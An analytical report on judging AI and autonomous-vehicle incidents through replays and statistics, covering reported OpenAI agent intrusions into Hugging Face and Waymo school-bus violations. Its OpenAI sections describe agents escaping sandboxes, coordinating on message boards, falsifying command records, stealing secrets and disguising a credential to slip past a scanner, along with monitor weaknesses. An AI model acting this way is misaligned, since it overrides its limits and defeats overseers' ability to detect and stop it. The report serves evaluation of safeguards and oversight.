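Warnings don't seem to help much. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge gave a third group of students extra instructions, reminding them that hindsight is 20/20 and asking them to think of ways the event might have gone differently, but 56.0% still found the city liable. With only about 25 students in each group, a reduction of as much as 29 points could have gone undetected, so this result alone is weak evidence. But Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier studies in which researchers warned people about the bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded them for unbiased answers, all without success. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

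Asking people to consider other outcomes reduces hindsight bias more when they have to give reasons. In the successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to state why another outcome might have occurred or list facts that supported it, and some bias still remained. The students in the mock trial only had to imagine alternatives, and many may not have done so.

Before seeing the patched version's results, an investigator could write down how the original version might have avoided the incident and how the patched version might still have failed. Her answers would also suggest held-out variants to test.

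She could also give two estimates, one using everything she knows and one using only what the developer knew. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When researchers then asked the same people for a foresight estimate, the average fell to 49.22%, about the same as for people who gave the foresight estimate first. This result is more encouraging than Fischhoff's, and giving a second estimate takes almost no effort.

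Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work best, because they can't be influenced by what they don't know. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials in two, so that jurors would judge the precautions before hearing what happened. They thought this might be the only way to eliminate the bias, but very hard to do, since a trial implies that something went wrong. Hiding the outcome is easier in one respect for AI incidents, because engineers can cut a log off at any point and show reviewers only the first part. But reviewers will recognize a famous incident, and they will suspect trouble in any log that someone asks them to review.

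Mixing in uneventful cases reduces that suspicion. Suppose reviewers get 20 logs, cut off at the same stage, and only one comes from an incident. If they flag that log and eight others as alarming, the warning signs were not very distinctive, because only one in nine flagged logs came from an incident. That share would be even lower in real use, where incidents are much rarer than one in 20. None of the experiments above tested this remedy directly, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

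Investigators could also use Caplan and colleagues' method to measure a panel's bias, giving half the reviewers the true ending and the other half a harmless one. If the two groups rate the developer's precautions about equally, the panel's verdict deserves more trust. A gap of 30 points would mean the ending had strongly influenced the verdict.

Records from before the incident are valuable because people misremember what they expected. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which people estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Staff who say after an incident that they expected it may be sincere but wrong, so a risk assessment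 dated before the incident is better evidence than an interview.

Engineers can protect the replay itself from hindsight by writing the plan before they run it. The plan should state the starting point, the number of runs, what will count as avoiding the incident, and how often they expect the original version to fail. That would keep them from moving the starting point or redefining success after a bad result. The plan can't remove hindsight from the fix, because the people who wrote the fix already knew what had gone wrong.

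### Later repairs as evidence

US courts keep some evidence of later repairs from juries. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters reasoned that a repair is not an admission of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents, and that companies might put off repairs if juries could hold the repairs against them.

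A judge may still admit evidence of a repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or proving ownership, control or feasibility if the defendant disputes it. If Cruise had told a federal jury that no software could have kept its car still after the collision, a plaintiff might have introduced the update to show otherwise. If Cruise had conceded that such software was possible, feasibility would no longer have been a reason to admit the update.

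The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury at issue in the lawsuit, so a developer's fix after one incident can be evidence in a suit over the next. Federal courts have often held that the rule excludes evidence of the repair but not of the investigation or tests that led to it. By that reasoning, a jury might see a replay of the original version. A replay of the patched version is harder to classify because it tests the repair.

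Rule 407 is probably more effective than telling jurors to ignore a repair, since such instructions had little effect in the drawbridge experiment. But jurors still know about the injury, so they can overestimate how foreseeable it was. The rule also doesn't apply to investigators at NHTSA or the NTSB, who need to know about the fix.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI's security practices were poor, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging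 Face Hack* (AFP, 2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs. The state says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and court orders to end the alleged practices.

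The earlier incidents may be the strongest part of the state's argument, because they could have alerted OpenAI to the danger without hindsight. This applies only to incidents from before the July attack, and it depends on how similar they were to that attack. An agent that reaches one forbidden website gives some warning that others may get out of a test, but much less warning that about 700 of them will attack another company together.

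The court would also need to know how many test runs passed without incident. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 1 in 12.5, while 80 in 10 million would be 1 in 125,000. Even the lower rate might justify a cheap safeguard if the possible harm were large enough, by the same reasoning that made the drawbridge operator worth hiring when the risk exceeded 10%.

OpenAI has replied that it is working to address such behavior by its models and that the case targets a problem "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than other labs'. But if the problem was already common before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

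California sued in state court, so the state's evidence law applies instead of Rule 407. Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code similarly bars using later precautions to prove negligence or culpable conduct. Even if the court admitted evidence of OpenAI's new guardrails, a replay in which they caught the intrusion would show at most that such guardrails were possible, not that anyone should have known in June that they were needed.

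OpenAI's account of the early signals it missed has a similar limitation, because its staff wrote it after they knew the outcome. A better check would be to give outside security experts the company's records from before July, mixed with records from tests that ended harmlessly, and ask which tests they would have stopped.

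## OpenAI's claims after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly looking for information on how the tests were scored. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement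 on July 21.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that four safeguards would have caught or curbed this behavior if they had been running.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's claim | What OpenAI ran | Details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads models' reasoning | Would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach | The monitor, on records of the incident | Number of runs, threshold for a page, false alarms |
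| Instructions and harness from its products | Can cut the tendency to compromise systems outside the task to under 1% of baseline | New hacking tests with and without them | Model, number of runs, baseline rate |
| Model that reviews risky commands | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each tested run | The reviewing model, on recorded runs | Number of runs and how OpenAI chose them, what counted as dangerous, false alarms |
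| Classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking | Would have flagged the high-risk replies as unsafe | The classifiers, apparently on replies from ExploitGym | Number of replies, threshold, false alarms |

OpenAI called the second and third results preliminary. It did not rerun the incident with the safeguard in place in any of these tests, so its conclusion that the safeguards would have changed what happened is an inference.

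Only the monitor is a fix for the kind of testing that went wrong. The other three protect OpenAI's products, and the company deliberately runs its hacking tests without the classifiers to find out what a model can do. Customers can learn something about the products from those three claims, but they are much less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether the next hacking test will stay contained.

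### The monitor that would have paged staff

A replay is a good way to test the monitor claim. A monitor only reads, so the agents would have behaved the same way until someone responded to it, and the recording is valid up to that point. The logs are incomplete, but a monitor needs only one clear sign of trouble, and the agents provided many. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and kept looking for a way to justify it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried hard to falsify the record of their commands but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

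The monitor would also have had many opportunities to flag something. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of the first message on July 8. If the monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one. The chances are surely not independent, because a monitor that misses one agent's behavior may miss the same behavior in all of them. Still, a monitor built for this purpose would quite likely have flagged something before July 11.

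"More than a day" is vague. By OpenAI's timeline, agents set up the board at 16:01 UTC on July 8 and first extracted protected data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, about 61 hours later. A page 25 hours before the breach and a page 60 hours before it would both fit the claim. The 25-hour page would have come too late for another victim, a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal. Agents broke into an application that customer was running on Modal at 08:30 on July 9, 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the time of the first page.

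OpenAI also used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitor it used to search old records, and it doesn't say whether the deployed monitor got the same improvements. It could easily check whether this tuning matters by running an older monitor on the same records, since it had reasoning monitors before July but had not switched them on for these tests. If the older monitor would also have paged someone in time, the tuning doesn't matter, and the fix is to switch the monitor on. OpenAI reports no result from such a check.

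False alarms matter more here than in most settings, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly alerted staff to about 1% of them, staff would have 200 alerts to check, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. OpenAI also hasn't shown how often its monitors miss behavior they should flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes an earlier account in which the company acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure this in open-ended real use.

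### A hundredfold reduction from better instructions

The experiment on instructions is the only one of the four with a reported comparison against a baseline. It also measures how agents behave rather than whether someone would have noticed. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It then compared its usual short instructions for research models with the longer instructions and harness from its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds.

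OpenAI says in one passage that the experiment's harness came from ChatGPT and in another that it came from Codex, its coding product. In both passages, it says the tendency "can" drop this far, so the figure may be the best of several results rather than the typical one.

The tests probably didn't include the research model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI stopped all use of it on July 25, within a week of discovering the incident. If so, nobody has shown that that model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, would have obeyed the better instructions.

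Supporting a figure this low also takes many runs. If agents under the ordinary instructions compromised outside systems in half of their runs, OpenAI would need about 600 runs under the product instructions, with no compromises, to be 95% confident that the new rate was below 1% of the original rate. If the original rate was 10%, it would need about 3,000.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't establish that the intrusion would not have happened. About 700 agents took part. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and even one agent that posts stolen passwords for the others can do a lot of harm. But most of the 700 joined an attack that other agents had already begun. If only ten would have started one without encouragement, the same reduction would leave an average of 0.1, or about a 10% chance that at least one agent would start an attack. So the reduction could leave an attack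 nearly certain or make it unlikely. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how often agents start attacks, how often they join them, and whether the agents in OpenAI's new test could communicate.

### Flags on recorded actions

Before Codex runs a command that needs special permission, OpenAI's reviewing model checks it and can block it or prompt the user to confirm it. For the replay, OpenAI gave the model recorded runs from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

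That is a strong result if the aim is to raise an alarm. In a run with 20 dangerous actions, a reviewer with an independent 60% chance of catching each one would miss all 20 about once in 90 million runs. The result is weaker for blocking the agent, because the agent can try again. A recording can't show what the agent would have done after the first block, since nothing blocked it at the time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked around a block. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner stopped it because its command contained a credential. It then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognized it, and stated in its reasoning that this was the purpose. In July, an agent that found such a trick could also have posted it for hundreds of other agents.

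The claim about the classifiers has a different weakness. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a classifier that looks for dangerous hacking would presumably flag much of the assigned work too. It might well have prevented the intrusion by making the whole test impossible. A flag on these replies is therefore not evidence that the classifier can distinguish an agent doing its task from one attacking another company.

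### What staff did when alarms went off

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before and during the incident, so an investigator has evidence of how they responded to alarms under the old rules.

On June 27 a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using an internal software server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required. The alert came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so it gave OpenAI much more warning than OpenAI says the new monitor would have given.

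Stopping that run might not have prevented the later break-in either. By July 4 the agents had overloaded the server, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weakness blocked. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. Staff had taken the alarm seriously and acted on it, which gained them about three days.

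The repair was too narrow partly because information didn't reach the people in charge. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet responders had identified the board on June 27, and another internal team had seen an agent using it in late May.

The alarm on July 19 led staff to stop the tests, but they didn't begin until 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. They also took full control of a machine outside their sandbox.

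OpenAI has responded to this history with new rules. Its monitors now notify security and research staff, and OpenAI's goal is for this to happen within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August the company was also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

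If staff had followed these rules on July 19, and the alert had counted as severe, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, before the theft of the 956 secrets, which is listed at 14:43. The rules would also have called for a pause on June 27, when responders confirmed that the activity was real. The rules are an improvement because staff used to need a reason to stop a test and now need a reason to let it continue. But responders who consider network scanning normal in a hacking test might still call such an alert false. The rule also doesn't specify how well staff must understand a problem before they restart, which is where the July 5 response fell short.

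Whether an alarm would have prevented the intrusion therefore also depends on the repair. If an investigator estimates a 95% chance that the monitor would page someone in time, an 80% chance that staff would then pause the tests, and a 60% chance that the company would fix the real problem before restarting them, the chance of preventing the intrusion is about 46%. OpenAI's replay provides evidence only about whether the monitor would page someone in time.

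### The replay OpenAI published in July

OpenAI described a different replay on July 20, before it announced its part in the intrusion. The replay involved a model that OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI doesn't identify this model as the one behind the intrusion, and an investigator shouldn't assume it was.

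During limited internal use, the model took actions its users had not wanted. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and also posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a run and can pause it. To test the new monitoring, engineers reran "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved.

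The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. In a footnote, the company conceded that the model might not repeat its misbehavior in each rerun, because of randomness and imperfections in rebuilding the environment.

This replay is better in one respect than the August tests of the monitor and the reviewing model. The agent ran live in a rebuilt environment, so the engineers could see what it did when a safeguard interrupted it. But the footnote undermines the comparison with the old safeguards. If the model misbehaved differently in the rerun, the new safeguards may have caught more because that misbehavior was easier to notice. OpenAI could have checked this by running the old safeguards on the new runs. OpenAI also doesn't say how many environments it used, how many times it ran each one, or whether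 the model in the replay had already received the extra training.

The judgement of low severity also deserves scrutiny, and OpenAI gives three examples. In one, the model turned off a protection unnecessarily. In another, it looked through other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command to kill every program it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. The last two might look more serious if the attempts had succeeded. To avoid outcome bias, a reviewer should rate what the model tried to do, preferably without knowing how each attempt ended.

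After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. Those weeks probably included the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement could still be true, because it concerns the restored model, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the hacking tests. A fix can therefore work well in one part of a company while agents in another part run without it.

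*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post on thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and explaining why in detail. It objected to treating such behavior as a practical problem to reduce incident by incident, arguing that the model will still get around its restrictions whenever it can. The replay can't resolve that objection because it tests whether safeguards catch the behavior, not whether the model is still disposed to attempt it.

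### What outsiders checked

No outsider has published a check of the August claims. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say whether these included claims about what a safeguard would have done. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI that the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned remedies were outside the scope of their work. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

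Their findings are still relevant to the monitor because they support the idea that the agents' reasoning revealed the attack, at least to someone reading it. The AI search used to produce these findings missed some of the falsified commands, but a monitor could miss such details and still notice that hundreds of agents were attacking another company.

Outsiders have also tested OpenAI's monitoring more directly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI's claim concerns the system it was running in late August, after further changes, so these results neither confirm nor refute it.

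### The September pause and later changes

Soon after the August report, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (September 4, 2026) reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages to a public German website over six weeks, using about 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways out of their restricted environment. Outside researchers announced the discovery. OpenAI can test a monitor on recorded incidents only if it knows about them, so a good result doesn't show how many others the monitor would miss.

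On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed.

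In September, less than a month after the August report, an order to stop a model apparently didn't work. This is evidence against the assumption that paging staff in July would have been enough, though it doesn't refute the claim that the August monitor would have paged them. The escape also shows that OpenAI's tighter network controls, which were part of its plan to prevent a repeat, had not yet closed every way out.

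OpenAI's later publications set a higher standard of proof than its August report met. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI argued that it should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It wrote that the documents should ideally form a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. The August report gave the claim about the monitor one sentence and did not explain how an alert would have led to the attack being prevented.

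In October OpenAI tried something closer to a test on held-out variants, by having its strongest models attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These attacks test containment better than a replay of the July incident, because the attackers could look for weaknesses that nobody had used before. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response, tested on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks, among other tests. An investigator would need to ask how this monitoring system differs from the one behind the August claim, since a result for one version may not hold for another.

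OpenAI has also worked on the step that failed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains models offline and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. By OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached the internet through the software server on May 26, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so a working automatic stop might have ended those runs without a human decision. The June 27 alert was about scanning inside OpenAI's own network, and the company may still depend on whoever is on call to judge alerts like that.

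## Checking a fix against what happens after release

After a developer releases a fix, people can count how often the failure recurs in new situations. They can use that count to check a claim about future incidents, much as OpenAI could check its forecasts of misbehavior against real conversations. But no later event has the same people, positions and timing as the original incident, so the count can't show whether the fix would have prevented that incident.

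Suppose a company says its new software would have kept a car stopped for a particular school bus in September. Later events are only indirect evidence about that claim. Even if the claim is true, a patched car might pass a stopped school bus in December for a different reason. A year without such a failure doesn't prove the claim either, because the September situation may never have come up again. But if the failure recurs in nearly the same situation and for the same reason, an investigator should doubt that the fix would have worked in September.

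### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its stop signals on. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin repeatedly drove past such buses, often after slowing or stopping. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software treated them as being in its way.

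Waymo's engineers found this fault in October. On November 5 the company assured the Austin school district that updates were in place to resolve the issue, but it only began installing the fix that day and finished on November 17. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated November 20, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving around the times when children ride buses, about eight hours a day. Waymo refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

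On December 1, two weeks after Waymo had updated its last car, another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus. The district's police chief said this showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10, but the cars already had the updated software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the total to 24. The NTSB lists another incident on January 14, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* describes one on March 25.

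NHTSA had been investigating since October 2025. On November 6, 2026, it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is still looking for the causes of these later incidents and has not found that the fix failed. The NTSB has not named a probable cause either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

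### What Waymo offered as evidence

Waymo wrote in its recall report that it had released the fix after "successful validation". It did not explain what the validation involved, whether engineers had replayed any of the recorded violations, or how often the old software failed under the same test. In January it told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, without giving a number.

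Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but Waymo did not publish the comparison in its report. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that, when asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall crash record, which includes twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Even if this figure is right, it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars pass stopped buses, because a car can pass many buses illegally without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that led to the recall.

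The claim about human drivers could still be true. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers, compared with 24 to Waymo. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars received about one in every 290 violations. They did better than average only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share.

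The same official also compared Waymo with people who received a violation during the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since its fleet meets far more buses than one person does, but it is relevant to the fix. Waymo can change every car at once, whereas each cited person has to learn separately, so an update that works should sharply reduce Waymo's failures.

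### Cameras on the buses

The evidence against Waymo's assurance came from cameras the company did not control. The district installed them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras send footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff screen it before district police decide whether to issue a citation.

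A developer that counts failures with its own software can miss the ones that software doesn't recognize. If a car doesn't detect that a bus's stop arm is out, it may pass the bus and record nothing unusual. A camera on the bus can still record the violation, and its video lets people check the developer's description of events. Waymo said its cars had proceeded only when nobody was in their path, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district described a student still in the road. Both accounts could be true if the student had already left the car's lane, which the video can show.

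The cameras also have limits. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case of the fault, on September 22, and that case led to no citation. Screening the footage also takes time. On November 20 the district reported three violations it had learned of in the previous two days, although all 19 had happened by November 14. A week with no reported violations may only mean that the contractor still has the footage. In a city without bus cameras, even a year without reports might be very weak evidence that a fix worked.

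An investigator with both lists can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose the cameras found 20 incidents and Waymo's monitoring found 30, with 15 on both lists. The cameras caught half of the incidents that Waymo knew about. If they also caught half of all incidents, their 20 would be half of a total of about 40. The two lists contain 35 different incidents, so about five are missing. This assumes that an incident one system misses is no harder for the other to catch. Heavy rain could hide an incident from both, and the estimate would then be too low.

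### The remote worker who answered "No"

The January 12 violation had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had fixed. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

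The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB did, because the board's report is preliminary. The human agent's answer was clearly wrong, but the software also contributed to the illegal pass. It sent the agent a question about a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, presumably because it could not settle the question itself, and then acted on a single wrong answer.

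If engineers stop a replay of the incident when the car asks for help, the software passes because the car has behaved correctly up to that point. If they include the agent's recorded "No", any version that acts on the agent's answer will drive on. Neither result shows whether the November fix works, because that fix was meant to stop the car from moving out of the bus's way. A useful fix for January 12 might have the car ask a second agent, or stay stopped while it can see an extended stop arm.

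The NTSB has described this error only for January 12, so an investigator shouldn't assume it also explains the December violations or the one on January 14.

### A failed fix, a different fault or a car without the update

When a failure comes back after a fix, an investigator should first find out which software the car was running. The five violations after Waymo's assurance all happened before it finished installing the update, so some or all of those cars may have lacked the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on November 14. Either the car in that last case had not received the update, or the update had not cured the fault. Waymo owns the cars and has records of their software, so it could easily resolve this by publishing which version the car in each of the five violations was running.

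If the car had the fix, the next step is to work out from the log why it moved. If it again decided that it was in the bus's way, the fix failed. If it didn't recognize the flashing lights, or a remote agent misled it, a different fault produced the same result.

Waymo's cars seem to have had more than one fault. The district recorded 19 violations by November 14, but Waymo linked only 12 citations, possibly including some from other cities, to the fault behind its recall. At least seven of the 19 must have had another cause, unless Waymo had not yet received or analyzed them. The district's count also begins in the first week of classes in August, about a month before the first known case of the fault. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all before approaching the bus, which differs from the behavior Waymo described in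 its recall.

Engineers can separate these explanations by replaying each later incident on the software from before and after the fix. Each incident is a real test case that wasn't used to develop the fix. If both versions drive past the bus for a reason unrelated to the fix, the second fault was probably there all along. If only the newer version does, the update may have introduced the fault, which is possible here because the update also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

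Whether a different fault counts against the developer depends on what it promised. In the recall report, Waymo described a remedy for one mechanism, and the error on January 12 doesn't contradict that. But in November Waymo had assured the district that the updates would resolve the issue, which for the district was cars passing its buses. NHTSA also defined the problem broadly, asking in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about the cars' ability to follow school bus laws in general.

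Sometimes a fix is installed in a car but turned off. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA opened a query into that recall in April 2024, and by early May it had counted 20 crashes involving cars with the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. For each crash, an investigator would therefore need the car's settings as well as its software version. The crash count alone can't show whether the update reduced crashes, because that also depends on how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after it.

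### Whether violations became rarer

A fix that still fails sometimes may have greatly reduced the number of failures. The incidents in Austin give a rough idea of the effect, although the published record may be incomplete.

| Period | Known violations in Austin | Whether cars had the fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | 14 | No |
| November 5 to 14 | 5 | Some did |
| November 18 to January 14, 2026 | 6 | Yes, according to Waymo |
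| January 15 to March 25 | 1 | Yes, according to Waymo |

Before the installation was complete, the district counted 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have expected about 12 in the eight weeks after November 17, and it recorded six. If nothing had improved, the chance of recording six or fewer would be about 5%. But if schools were closed for holidays for three of those weeks, the expected number falls to about eight, and that chance rises to about 31%. The first two months therefore don't show whether the fix helped.

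Over the next ten weeks, the district would have recorded about 15 violations at the old rate, but only one is known. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, roughly 20 school weeks had passed without a citation by early November, which puts Austin's rate below about one every seven weeks with 95% confidence. So the cars probably improved, but mostly after mid-January. Waymo had said it would make further updates as needed, and these may explain more of the improvement than the November fix does.

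In early December, Waymo had also tested two cars with the district, driving them around seven buses of different makes in a district parking lot for four hours. School Transportation News reported that two or three more violations followed. The session may still have been useful, since Waymo described it as collecting data on light patterns and may have needed months to use what it learned. But the later violations show how little a short test can rule out. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000 and the session included 100 encounters, it had only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure.

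NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate may still have fallen. Waymo finished the installation about 13 weeks into the school year, and NHTSA opened its query about 35 school weeks later. If the agency's count covers all of those weeks and half the incidents fell in each period, the weekly rate dropped by more than 60%. If the count stops in mid-January 2026, it includes only about five school weeks after the fix, and a majority of incidents in that time would mean the rate more than doubled. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA has marked the total as confidential. Outsiders would need the date of each incident and the number of buses the cars met to tell which is closer to the truth.

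Any answer will also cover only part of Waymo's operation. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

### How many clean miles a fix needs

At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, provided the cameras caught every violation. Fixes for rare failures take far longer to check. If a failure happens once in M miles on average, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−m/M). That chance drops to 5% when m is about 3M, so showing that the failure rate had fallen below the two ends of Cruise's recurrence estimate would take about 30 million and 300 million miles without a failure.

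A single failure during that time doesn't prove that the fix made no difference, but the fleet then has to drive more miles to show that the rate has fallen. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first school bus investigation, reported that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. The table uses that figure to convert miles into time.

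| Failures since the fix | To show a rate below 1 in 10 million miles | To show a rate below 1 in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million miles (15 weeks) | 300 million miles (2.9 years) |
| 1 | 47 million miles (24 weeks) | 474 million miles (4.6 years) |
| 2 | 63 million miles (31 weeks) | 630 million miles (6.1 years) |

These distances show only that the failure rate is below the old one. To show that a fix has made the failure ten times rarer, a fleet needs ten times as many clean miles. It also needs more miles if some failures go unnoticed. If people notice only half the failures, the 30 million miles become 60 million.

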